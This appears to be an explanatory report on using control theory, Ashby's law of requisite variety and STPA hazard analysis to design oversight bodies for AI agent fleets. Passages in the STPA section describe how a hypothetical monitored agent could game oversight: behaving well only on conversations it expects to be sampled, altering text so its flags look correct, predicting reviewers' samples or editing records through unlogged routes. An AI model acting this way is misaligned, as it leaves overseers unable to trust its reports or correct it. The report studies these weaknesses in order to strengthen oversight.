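# Control theory and cybernetics as tools for designing AI oversight bodies

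## Background: feedback, control and the bodies that oversee AI

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make a system behave as desired by measuring it and acting on it. Cybernetics is the broader study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. Both fields took many of their early examples from hardware such as steam engines and ships' steering gear. Their central problem is how one system can keep another within bounds with incomplete information about it, limited time and limited ways to change it. Anyone who supervises artificial intelligence faces the same problem.

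In this report, the governed system is whatever somebody intends to keep within bounds. It can be a heated house, a company's whole programme of model development, or a fleet of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers over many steps, with little or no human help). The overseer consists of the people, procedures and tools that observe the governed system and can act on it. An oversight body is an overseer that is an institution, such as a safety team or a regulator.

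### The feedback loop

A feedback loop is a repeated cycle of observing a system, comparing its state with the desired one, acting, and observing again. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* introduces it with a household thermostat. The governed system is the house, the quantity to be controlled is its air temperature, and the sensor is a thermometer. The thermostat compares the reading with the temperature the occupant has chosen. If the room is too cold, it opens the gas valve of the furnace, which is the means of action. The disturbance is the heat lost through the walls and any open door, and without heating the house would cool to the outdoor temperature. Once the room is slightly warmer than the chosen temperature, the furnace shuts off, the room cools, and the cycle starts again.

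The remaining part is loop delay, the time between a change in the governed system and the response taking effect. Suppose a room must stay above 18°C, the thermostat turns on the furnace at 19°C, and the room loses a tenth of a degree each minute until warm air arrives. With the same sensor and furnace, a five-minute delay lets the temperature fall to 18.5°C, while a fifteen-minute delay lets it fall to 17.5°C, which is below the limit.

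Why bother with feedback at all, when one could work out the right setting in advance and leave it? The same chapter answers with a car on cruise control. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill slope takes away 5 mph. A controller with no speedometer sets the throttle to 6.5 degrees, which gives 65 mph on the flat, and on a 1% slope the car slows to 60. Now let the controller read the speed *y*, compare it with the target *r*, and open the throttle by 10 degrees for each mph of shortfall. With *w* for the slope in per cent, the two relations are

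y = 10u − 5w and u = 10(r − y), which together give y = (100r − 5w) / 101.

The slope now slows the car by 5/101 mph, or about 0.05 mph. The car also runs about 0.6 mph below the target on level ground, but the driver can cancel that by setting the target slightly high. Engineers call the first arrangement open-loop and the second closed-loop. A rule that a regulator writes once and never checks against results is also open-loop, and it works only as well as its author's forecast of future conditions.

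Reacting harder to every error improves on this only up to a point. The calculations above leave out time, and in a system that responds late, a strong correction arrives after the need for it has passed and pushes the system too far the other way. Wiener noted in *Cybernetics* (1948) that a badly designed thermostat can send a house into violent temperature swings. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a control textbook, also lists instability as a drawback of feedback, along with the errors that a noisy sensor feeds into the system.

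The sensor can also cause problems. A thermostat beside a fire reads warm even when the study is cold. The textbook chapter also includes a story, possibly apocryphal, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated. The worker was controlling the reading instead of the temperature of the batch, a problem familiar to anyone who has managed people by targets.

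An overseer also has to observe the results of its own orders. Wiener gives the example of a railway signalman who pulls a lever to move a distant switch. The switch may be frozen, or snow may have bent the signal arm, so each has a telltale, an indicator in the signal tower that shows its actual position. The signalman is a human link in a feedback chain. Without the telltale, that chain is broken, because he can pull the lever but can't tell whether the switch moved. Similarly, an AI developer that revokes an agent's permission has to check that this has actually stopped the agent.

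### Where the ideas came from

Feedback devices are far older than the theory. Float valves regulated water clocks in antiquity, and around 1788 James Watt's workshop fitted steam engines with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that closed the steam valve as the engine sped up. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first systematic study of when such devices are stable. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had that paper in mind when he named the new field "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman. "Governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin. MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011) traces the influence of Wiener's book on fields including political science, bioengineering and computer science.

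The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote the first textbook on cybernetics. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) treats regulation without tying it to any particular machinery, so its law of requisite variety can apply to an office as well as to an engine. Under this law, a regulator's range of responses limits how far it can narrow the range of outcomes.

Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960 made control theory more mathematical. *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems* recounts that theorists before then, including Wiener, mostly described a system by its responses to stimuli. The state-space approach describes the system's internal state. For example, the thermostats in two houses can both read 20°C although one house has warm walls and the other has walls that froze overnight. The second house will cool faster when the furnace stops, so wall temperature is part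 of the house's state even though the thermostat never measures it. Kalman asked when an observer can work out such hidden quantities from measurements, a property called observability, and when the available actions can move a system from any state to any other, which is called controllability. According to Bissell's history of automatic control, these methods spread rapidly because of demand for missile control during the Cold War.

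Stafford Beer, a British operations researcher, began applying cybernetics to management in the late 1950s, in industries including steelmaking and publishing. He later set out a model of the functions an organisation needs to survive, and tried the ideas on Chile's economy.

Some writers doubt that ideas from control theory and cybernetics apply well outside their original fields. *Cybernetics* (1996), a caustic notebook entry, describes a science that dissolved into others, and argues that control in animals, machines and societies is alike only in general ways, such as needing a channel for information. In 2021 its author added a partial retraction, saying it had been too optimistic to assume that everyone who needed the lesson about working feedback channels had already learned it. Some social theorists object more radically that outsiders can disturb a social system but never control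 it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reply in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the alternatives these theorists recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, look very much like indirect control.

That reply seems right within its limits, and it leaves room for a modest use of control theory. A missing sensor or a late response is a defect in a regulator, as it is in a furnace. The theory's formulas, however, require an accurate description of how the system behaves, which is seldom available for a company or an AI model. Numbers calculated for an oversight body are therefore better read as rough bounds than as predictions.

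### Three kinds of overseer

The overseers of AI differ mainly in how close they stand to the governed system.

A laboratory's own safety and security teams are the overseers closest to its AI systems. They can read logs of what agents did, test models before release, examine a model's internal workings and follow a training run as it happens. They can also act quickly, by withdrawing an agent's permissions or pausing the run. Their weakness is that they work for the company whose product they may need to delay. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) lists internal pressure and worries about liability among the reasons management review fails, and whistleblower protection and independent reporting channels among the conditions such review needs.

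Outside evaluators may be companies, non-profit groups or government institutes. They test models or check a developer's safety claims, generally seeing only what the developer agrees to show them, often for a short period before release. They mainly produce reports, and a damning report may persuade a developer to wait. But evaluators rarely hold stop authority, the recognised power of an identified person or body to halt a system or a decision. Manheim and Homewood describe further problems with testing before release: testers fail to foresee some failures, they drift towards the failures that are easiest to test for, and better models keep making their work out of date.

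Public regulators are the most distant overseers and usually have the strongest formal powers. Depending on the law, a regulator can demand documents, order changes, impose fines or keep a product off the market. It relies mostly on company filings for information, along with complaints, press reports and occasional whistleblowers. Its orders then have to go through legal procedures. Manheim and Homewood associate external oversight with two failures, late detection and irreversible harm. They think such oversight depends on arrangements made in advance and on outsiders learning of the risks early.

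The overseers with the most information are therefore the least independent, and those with the most legal power tend to learn of problems last. In practice, the three kinds of overseer often work in sequence, where a laboratory's monitoring team finds a problem, an evaluator confirms it and a regulator acts on it. This can combine good information with legal power, but every handover adds to the loop delay.

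### Oversight and control

People loosely call all of this work "oversight". Manheim and Homewood object that laws and standards, including the EU's AI Act, rely on the word without making clear what it requires. They define control as operational measures taken before a system runs, or while it is running, to prevent a failure. Oversight, as they define it, either happens after the fact or is part of policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one.

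Before operation, controls include programmed limits on what an agent may do and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, also happens early, but it is oversight because finding a flaw does not fix it. During operation, a person who must approve each important action exercises control. An alarm that calls someone to look at odd behaviour is oversight, and it prevents harm only if that person has a control to use. After operation, very little is left to control. Log reviews, appeals against automated decisions and liability for damage are all oversight. They can undo harm that is reversible, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent transfer. Otherwise they help by changing what happens next time, usually by prompting somebody to install a new control.

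The distinction depends partly on where one sets the boundary of the system. An inspector at the end of an automated production line can count as an overseer of the line or as part of a larger system that includes inspection. Manheim and Homewood accept both descriptions but want managers to choose one and document it, since the choice can affect how people run the plant.

Oversight meant to prevent harm must be backed by control. An evaluator may detect every dangerous behaviour, but if the company has no procedure for withdrawing a model, the evaluator can only record what went wrong. Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee control either. In some automated systems the human is there only to meet a formal requirement, and the system is not designed to act on their judgement. As a crude measure of supervision, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation.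 If reviewers look at half of an agent fleet's actions, spot 80% of the failures among them and correct 90% of those, they deal with only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of failures.

### Why speed matters

Supervision fails when harm occurs before anyone can respond. When humans are the supervisors, response time includes the time they need to understand what they are seeing. Engineers have long handled this problem in parts such as a car's fuel injectors by building in strict limits instead of relying on human supervision. This works because the designers understand the injector thoroughly and its job is narrow, neither of which is true of general-purpose AI agents.

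Developers now run agents in large numbers. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each taking one action a minute that a careful person would want to check. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can check 30 an hour, so checking all 60,000 would take 2,000 reviewers working without a break. Missing an action can have serious consequences. Chin and colleagues cite an incident in which AI agents working on codebases at Amazon Web Services, a large cloud provider, inadvertently shut them down and disrupted communications around the world. Manheim and Homewood argue that live oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is not meaningful, because even the programmers who work on such software often do not understand what a change will do. If they are right, more reviewers might not have helped much.

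AI also does a growing share of AI development, which speeds up the governed system in another way. An evaluator's report describes the model as it was during testing. If the developer's next model arrives before anyone acts on the report, the feedback loop is correcting a model that is already out of date. Developers have begun to treat automated AI research as a risk in its own right. Meta's 2026 safety policy, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, gives autonomous AI research as an example of a capability that could contribute to loss of control.

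Anyone designing or judging an oversight body can put it through the following tests, in this order:

1. **Draw the loop.** Identify who observes the governed system, what standard they compare it with and how they can act, and choose the quantities that must stay within bounds.
2. **Compare ranges.** Set the overseer's available responses against the things that can go wrong.
3. **Make up any shortfall.** Work out how far filters, sampling and automated review can close the gap, and what they will miss.
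4. **Time the loop.** Measure from the first sign of trouble to the moment a response takes effect, and compare the result with the time that harm needs to develop.
5. **Test observability.** Check whether the overseer can infer what matters inside the governed system from the measurements it receives.
6. **Test controllability.** Check whether the actions open to the overseer can in fact change what happens, including by stopping it.
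7. **Examine the organisation.** Check whether the body has the management functions that would let it go on doing all this as conditions change.

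## Draw the control loop and choose what must stay within bounds

Drawing a control loop starts with the quantity the overseer wants to protect. Ashby called this an essential variable. It has to stay within stated bounds, and if it leaves them, the regulator has failed, however well everything else went. Blood oxygen is an essential variable for a patient under anaesthetic. "Safe AI" can't be one, because nobody can say what measurement would put it out of bounds.

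Safety engineers turn a vague worry into something measurable by first naming a loss, an outcome the people responsible find unacceptable. They then name a hazard, a state of the system that leads to the loss when conditions are bad enough. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) do this for AI coding agents inside a generic frontier laboratory, a company that develops the most capable models. One of their hazards is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. The corresponding constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed them at all times. An overseer still needs a way to measure breaches, and could count the days on which a model ran with permissions that its last evaluation did not cover, with an upper bound of zero.

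The variable to keep within bounds should describe an outcome, not the overseer's own activity. A review team can complete every check on its list while the harm it exists to prevent doubles. Choosing variables in pairs also helps, because an overseer who tracks only harmful changes could appear to succeed by switching off all the agents.

The remaining parts of the loop are the sensor, the decision rule and the means of action. For each part, the designer writes down what it consists of and who holds it, by job title if not by name.

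### A fleet that takes 200,000 actions a day

Consider a company whose AI agents take 200,000 consequential actions a day. These are actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace, such as editing a customer's record, sending a message, spending money or altering running software. Ten reviewers each check 80 actions a day, which at six minutes apiece fills an eight-hour shift. People therefore see 800 actions, or 0.4% of the total, and the other 199,200 go through without anyone looking at them. A first drawing of the loop might look like this:

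| Part of the loop | Entry for the fleet | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Essential variable and bound | Unauthorised changes to customer records: at most 20 a day | Risk committee |
| Sensor | Ten reviewers, each checking 80 logged actions a day chosen at random | Head of review |
| Decision rule | Two confirmed cases in a week trigger a suspension of editing rights | Duty safety manager |
| Means of action | Withdraw the agents' permission to edit customer records | Engineer on call |
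| Check on the result | Confirm in the database's own log that the edits have stopped | Duty safety manager |

The completed table shows a weakness in the sensor. If the fleet makes 20 unauthorised changes a day, one action in 10,000 is bad, and 800 random checks a day will catch an average of 0.08, or one every twelve or thirteen days. The risk committee can therefore infer very little about whether the fleet is within its bound from a week in which the checks find nothing. The company needs a better sensor, or it should make weaker claims about what the current one can detect.

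The column of holders is the easiest to leave vague. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed their generic laboratory from developers' published safety frameworks, enacted law and similar documents, and found four control actions with no named holder: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, reporting incidents, and pausing, restricting or rerouting the agents' work. The documents named someone who could temporarily expand deployment before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have internal owners for all of these tasks and not disclose them. An outside evaluator cannot tell an undisclosed owner from a missing one, but a company could resolve this by publishing the job title of the person responsible.

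The company's loop also sits inside larger ones. Steen, Timan and colleagues (2024) draw nested loops like these for a team of soldiers and reconnaissance robots in *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI*. Each robot corrects its own movements using its sensors, the soldiers steer it using its camera, and commanders instruct the soldiers based on the soldiers' reports. Further loops can run back to the software's developer and into the law. The researchers warn that feedback has to reach the right people, at the right moment and in a form they can act on. In the fleet example, if a reviewer finds a bad edit and tells only the engineer, the engineer repairs that agent but the risk committee never learns that its bound may be wrong.

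### What being in control requires

A complete table does not show that anybody is in control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. If the fleet was already making only five unauthorised changes a day before the company hired any reviewers, staying under 20 is no evidence that the reviewers are having any effect.

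On this account, being in control has four conditions. The first is the ability to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. A risk committee that cannot agree on a bound has lost this ability, like a deadlocked parliament. A committee that cannot revise its bound has lost part of the ability, which becomes a problem when the fleet doubles in size or starts handling medical records. Goals can also drift without anyone deciding to change them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a research community that slides from publishing good work to maximising the number of publications. Review teams run the same risk if managers count only completed checks.

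The overseer also needs a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. A formal procedure doesn't guarantee that the loop works, as a case from May 2026 shows. Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people read as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, an AI tool had generated the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. Staff reportedly added the slogan later and never submitted it for approval, so it bypassed all four stages.

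Another condition is requisite variety, Ashby's requirement of a wide enough range of responses.

The last condition is that the goals of the people and subsystems inside the loop fit the goal of the whole. They only need to fit where they affect each other, so a delivery company can ignore a driver's wish to learn the guitar. In the fleet example, the engineer on call can withdraw editing rights but has a reason to hesitate if the company judges engineers by how rarely the service goes down. Teams at the same level can also have conflicting goals, as when the review team wants detailed logs and the team running the database wants small ones.

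Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to a particular goal and a particular party. They define a function f(g, s) that returns "yes" if system *s* can reliably achieve goal *g*. A party controls *g* if it has a system available for which f(g, s) is "yes". It may control one goal without controlling another, even a sub-goal of the first. A company can therefore keep its fleet within the company's own bound while a regulator that cares about the same customer records has no working control loop.

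The four conditions work better as a checklist than as a diagnosis because, as the authors acknowledge, they overlap. A team chasing an outdated target, for example, counts both as misaligned and as unable to reset its goals. The definition also leaves whoever sets the goal to decide what "plausible" and "reliable" mean, so an oversight body has to define both terms when it writes down its bounds.

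### Finding feedback that is missing or wrong

Safety engineers have a more systematic way to search a control loop for faults. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which the engineer Nancy Leveson introduced, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints, which can happen even when no component has broken. For example, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) lists causes of the 2005 Texas City oil refinery explosion, including a control board that did not give operators accurate information and an emergency relief system that did not allow for an overfilled tower. Few of the causes involved random equipment failures.

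*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method built on this model. The analyst begins with losses and hazards, then draws the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. In the fleet example, the duty manager could fail to withdraw editing rights when necessary, withdraw them unnecessarily, withdraw them at the wrong time, or restore them too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why a competent person might do any of these things.

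Often the person had a false picture of the system, which STPA calls a flawed process model. The analyst then follows the feedback lines to find out whether the information was missing, incorrect or late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case of this kind, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag any planned bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Human controllers get feedback by sampling both flagged and unflagged conversations and by comparing the agent's flags with threats they learn about from other sources.

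Sampling the unflagged conversations is essential because flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not a missed bomb plot. According to the analysis, this feedback can still go wrong in several ways. The controllers may miscalculate the error rate from their samples. Suspects may adopt new code words, leaving the controllers with an outdated idea of what the agent can detect. An agent that knows something about the sampling method might behave well only on the conversations it expects the controllers to check, or it might alter a conversation's text so that its flagging looks correct.

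In a subtler scenario, an agent is instructed to flag every use of a certain term but stops complying because the false alarms would swamp the human analysts. The controllers notice the missing flags in their samples. The samples are accurate, but the controllers do not know why the agent departed from its instructions, so they force it to obey, which makes a real threat easier to miss.

The same search identifies three possible faults in the fleet's oversight that are not in the table. The agents may be able to predict which 800 actions the reviewers will pick. The log may come from the agents' own reports instead of the database. An agent may also be able to change a customer record by a route that leaves no log entry. With any of these faults, the reviewers' workload and weekly report would still look normal.

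Missing feedback can also show where an overseer needs outside help. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) suggests that an unsafe command may reveal a need for continuous monitoring or external scrutiny. Where a hazard depends on what a model can do, the analysis can help set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra safeguards apply.

So far this work shows that STPA can generate plausible hazards for AI systems. Because the intelligence agency it studies is hypothetical, it cannot show whether fixing those hazards prevents accidents. Barrett and colleagues also restrict their detailed analysis to a simple loop in normal operation, leaving out systems that modify their own training and interactions among several agents. They say that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. An oversight body should therefore repeat the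 exercise, especially after a quiet period, because organisations grow complacent when nothing has gone wrong and their understanding of the system goes out of date.

### From a legal duty to an intervention

A regulator often starts from a legal duty. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a legal condition becomes an essential variable only when someone makes it measurable, senses it through some channel, connects the reading to a decision rule, and ties the rule to an intervention.

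Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability of people to intervene and override them. For the fleet, a measurable version might be that an authorised person had at least ten minutes in which to cancel any bulk deletion of customer records. The sensor would record who was on duty, what powers they held and when the ten minutes began. Under the decision rule, a deletion may proceed only if an authorised person was on duty and had the full ten minutes. The intervention is a lock that keeps the deletion waiting until both conditions are met. The company needs the sensor to check whether its policy is being followed, and the lock to prevent breaches rather than just record them.

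Most of Janssen's argument concerns the sensor. An ordinary log records that an action happened, when it happened and whether the system permitted it. That is not enough to determine whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on who held authority at that moment and how much time they had. Janssen concludes that a record can support a legal finding only if it both assigns events to the relevant legal categories and includes the relation between events on which the finding depends.

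A bank's information barrier shows why both are necessary. One agent may read confidential files about a merger, and another may send messages to the trading desk. The bank permits each action, so even a tamper-proof log of both will show nothing irregular. The barrier has failed only if information from the files reached the message. To show whether it did, the log must mark the files as confidential and the desk as a forbidden destination for their contents, and trace which sources the message drew on. Logging more actions without these details would not help.

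The core of this argument is close to a truism, since nobody can read a fact from a record that does not contain it. Its practical importance depends on whether real companies' logs lack these details and whether experts could reconstruct them anyway. Janssen proposes an experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases, one from a bare log, one from a log with information about origins, and one from a fully labelled record. Janssen says the argument is false or trivial if the panel with bare logs answers these questions as well as the panel with full records. The report describes the protocol but gives no results.

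The claim covers only yes-or-no facts about particular events. Janssen excludes properties such as fairness, which depend on a pattern across many decisions. Even a good record may be falsified or arrive too late. A law can also influence conduct without a live loop, since the prospect of a lawsuit may make a company careful, and a court can hear witnesses as well as read logs. A regulator needs the four links when it intends to keep something within bounds as events unfold, which is the usual purpose of overseeing fast systems.

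### Who chose the goal

Everything so far assumes that somebody may legitimately fill in the top row of the table. In *Control*, the political economist Mueller objects to this assumption where cybernetics is applied to society. Mueller argues that society is neither a machine nor an animal, and has no single objective or steersman. Many people with different interests and wills do the steering, and they disagree about who should be in charge as well as where to go. Drawing society as one loop with one target treats this political conflict as already settled. In a follow-up essay, *The Road to a Social Cybernetics*, Mueller (2026) expects people to be asking versions of this question for the next 20 to 30 years.

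Mueller's objection has less force inside a company. Mueller writes that an organisation is supposed to have a well-specified objective, and in that respect resembles a designed machine more than a society does. A laboratory's safety team can therefore reasonably draw a control loop around its own agents. A regulator has more difficulty because it acts for people who want incompatible things. Barrett and colleagues, approaching the same problem from engineering, note that governments, companies and civil society may all accept that AI needs constraints and still disagree about which ones. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in voting theory, to suggest that it may be impossible to combine these preferences into one coherent set without violating some condition of fairness.

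An overseer pursues some goal whether or not anybody writes it down, and people can challenge a written one. If the goal is "at most 20 unauthorised changes a day", a customer can ask why 20 is acceptable, who decided it, and why the company counts changes to records but not messages sent in customers' names. A promise to deploy AI responsibly gives the customer much less to challenge. Carlucci and colleagues make a similar point about their own methods, which still use analysts' judgements but open them to audit.

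de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, offer some evidence that outsiders can use such a drawing. They studied a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess whether people qualify for welfare benefits. The city describes it in a public register of algorithms. The researchers brought together municipal staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city, to map the system around the tool, and then used the maps in an STPA analysis. The participants' contributions revealed hazards that the register alone would not have shown, including wrongful denial of benefits and people's inability to contest a wrong decision.

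The study had eight participants, and the researchers did not invite benefit applicants. It also shows that being able to criticise a goal is different from being able to change it. The ombudsmen have a mandate from the city council, and the municipality must cooperate with their investigations. The civil society groups have no formal authority and rely on publicity and persuasion. To address Mueller's objection, the table therefore needs another row naming who may challenge the essential variable or its bound, and who must answer them.

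## Compare the overseer's range of responses with what can go wrong

An overseer can have a complete control loop and still lack a suitable response to much of what goes wrong. A duty manager who can only suspend editing rights cannot stop an agent from sending customers false refund offers. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on how much stays uncontrolled when an overseer has too few responses. The law is arithmetic, and it holds only under a condition that people who apply it often leave out.

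### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby presents regulation as a game. One player picks a disturbance, then the regulator sees the choice and picks a response. A table gives the outcome of each pairing, and the regulator wins if the outcome is acceptable.

Suppose a company's purchasing agents can overspend their daily budget by $1,000 to $8,000, in whole thousands. The overseer can do nothing or cancel a standing order worth $4,000. The table shows the remaining overspend in thousands of dollars, with a minus sign for money left over.

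| Original overspend | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Cancel the order | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance, so the two responses together can produce any given outcome for at most two disturbances. Eight disturbances must therefore leave at least four outcomes. The overseer reaches that minimum by cancelling the order whenever the overspend exceeds $4,000, which leaves an overspend of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000.

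In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r/c* outcomes. Four responses could bring the outcomes down to two, and eight could bring them down to one. Ashby takes logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. In bits (logarithms to base 2), eight disturbances have a variety of 3 and two responses have a variety of 1, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, which is four outcomes. Writing V for variety in bits, the law is

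V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

An overseer doesn't usually need to reduce all disturbances to a single outcome. If the company tolerates any overspend up to $4,000, the two responses in the table are enough. The law can show that an overseer has too few responses, but an overseer with enough responses can still fail if they are the wrong ones. Suppose the standing order is worth only $1,000. The overseer still has two responses and can still reduce eight disturbances to four outcomes, but an original overspend of $6,000, $7,000 or $8,000 now stays above the limit whatever the overseer does.

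### How much information has to get through

The count gives a daily fault the same weight as one that happens once in ten years. Ashby also derives a version that uses entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain something is, which takes probabilities into account. Write H(D), H(R) and H(E) for the entropy of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The earlier condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): for a fixed response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

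H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E),

and therefore H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The equality holds because both sides are the joint entropy of disturbance and response. The last step holds because learning the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain.

H(R|D) measures inconsistency in the overseer's responses. If two duty managers treat the same fault differently, this term is positive and the minimum uncertainty of the outcomes rises. An overseer who ignores the fault and tosses a coin has H(R|D) = H(R), so the coin tosses don't reduce that minimum.

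Entropy can make rare disasters look unimportant. Suppose the smallest overspend accounts for 93% of cases and each of the other seven for 1%. The entropy of the disturbances drops from 3 bits to about 0.56. Two responses can supply up to 1 bit, so the entropy version no longer sets a minimum on the variety of outcomes. By the count, there must still be at least four different outcomes in the long run. An overseer whose job is to prevent rare catastrophes should rely on the count.

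Ashby's third version is that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. Information about the disturbance has to pass through the regulator and shape the response. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions whose manoeuvres generate 10 million bits a day in total. Ten signallers can deliver 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, and the general can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. Both channels are far too small, and hiring more signallers would not help because the orders are the tighter limit. A public regulator has the same problem if it improves its monitoring but keeps a slow procedure for issuing orders.

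The fleet of agents takes 200,000 actions a day. If one action in 10,000 is bad and bad actions occur independently, identifying all of them takes about 295 bits a day. Ten reviewers who together make 800 yes-or-no judgements a day can supply up to 800 bits, so Ashby's law does not rule out control by them. However, reviewing 800 actions chosen at random yields only about 1.2 of the 295 bits. Better filtering could direct the reviewers to actions that are more likely to be bad.

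### Why a stop button can be enough

All of these limits depend on the condition that no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Ashby imposed it to exclude tables that make the regulator's game too easy, but some real tables are that easy. Suppose the overseer of the purchasing agents can also freeze all spending before the day's orders go out. A freeze results in no spending whichever of the eight faults was coming. The overseer therefore needs to know only whether there is a fault, and a button with two positions, run and stop, is enough to deal with all eight.

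Ashby also covers cases in between, where every response gives each of its outcomes for *k* different disturbances. The minimum variety of the outcomes then falls by a further log *k*. With eight disturbances, two responses and *k* = 2, the minimum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit, or two outcomes instead of four.

Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) apply the law to AI engineering in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, but they leave this condition out. They require a stable regulator to have at least as much variety in its output as the regulated system has in its input. The stop button works, but it would fail that requirement.

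Stopping the fleet interrupts its service. A one-hour halt holds up about 8,300 actions, nearly all of them harmless. If the company has also set a minimum for completed work, a long stop falls short of it. Stopping may not lead to the same safe outcome every time. When agents are moving a customer database between servers, stopping after five minutes leaves different problems to fix than stopping after fifty. Whether anyone is able and willing to stop the fleet is a separate question about controllability.

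A stop button is one of several defences that work without telling disturbances apart. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell protects it from both bites and blows, with an unarmoured fencer, who must watch for and parry each thrust. Spending caps and sandboxes work like the shell, while reviewers have to spot each problem and respond to it, as the fencer does. Shell-like defences suit an overseer with few responses, as long as they don't block too much useful work.

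### What an overseer can do and what it will do

A list of formal powers may overstate an overseer's variety. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in operation. They hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. For example, a heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but that power is of little use if someone has configured the system never to run at maximum.

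Suppose a company's emergency manual contains eight responses, one for each of eight faults, but the night manager may use only two of them without a director's approval. If each response produces a different outcome for each fault, the night manager can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below four while the director is asleep. With all eight responses, the minimum would be one. A public regulator may also leave its formal powers unused because it fears losing in court. Records of past interventions and realistic drills are therefore better evidence of the range of responses an overseer can actually use than a statute or a manual.

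There are good reasons to restrict an overseer's choices. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and alignment, in which rules that keep the parts of an organisation working towards its goals also tend to reduce what those parts can do. A delivery company, for example, limits its drivers' discretion to keep them aligned with its goals, but loses some flexibility when a road closes. Requiring two signatures before a shutdown guards against misuse, but it also means that one person can no longer order a shutdown alone. A company that adds such a rule should then recount the responses still available, especially at night and on holidays.

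### The good regulator theorem

Writers who apply Ashby's law often pair it with a theorem from Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is much weaker than this title, which suggests that an overseer needs a detailed understanding of the AI agents it supervises.

It assumes a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities, a regulator that can respond differently to each state, and a table of outcomes. The best regulators are those that minimize the entropy of the outcomes. If one of these regulators sometimes gave response A and sometimes response B in the same state, with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy further by always choosing the response whose outcome is already at least as common overall, so it would not be among the best. If A and B lead to the same outcome, the regulator needs only one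 of them in that state. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response in the same state, which means that its response is a function of the system's state.

In the theorem, a "model" is just that function. The rule "cancel the order if the overspend exceeds $4,000" would count. So would "always press stop", which a person could follow without knowing anything about the system. If stopping always has the same result, that rule makes the outcome perfectly predictable. But low entropy doesn't guarantee safety, because an overseer could produce the same bad outcome every time.

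Janssen adds that the theorem applies only to an overseer that senses, decides and can affect what happens next, which excludes a body that only evaluates past events. Chin and colleagues conclude from the theorem that decision-makers need a good model of their environment, including the future effects of their own interventions. This advice is sensible because a manager who does not know what a shutdown will do may make things worse, but it does not follow from the theorem, which does not require a regulator to predict anything.

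### One audit against a changing fleet

Janssen uses the law of requisite variety to argue that a one-time audit, as the only form of oversight, is the wrong kind of regulator for a fleet of agents. The agents choose their actions as they go, so they keep producing new combinations of behaviour, while the audit acts only once. He presents this as a qualitative application of the law, not a proof.

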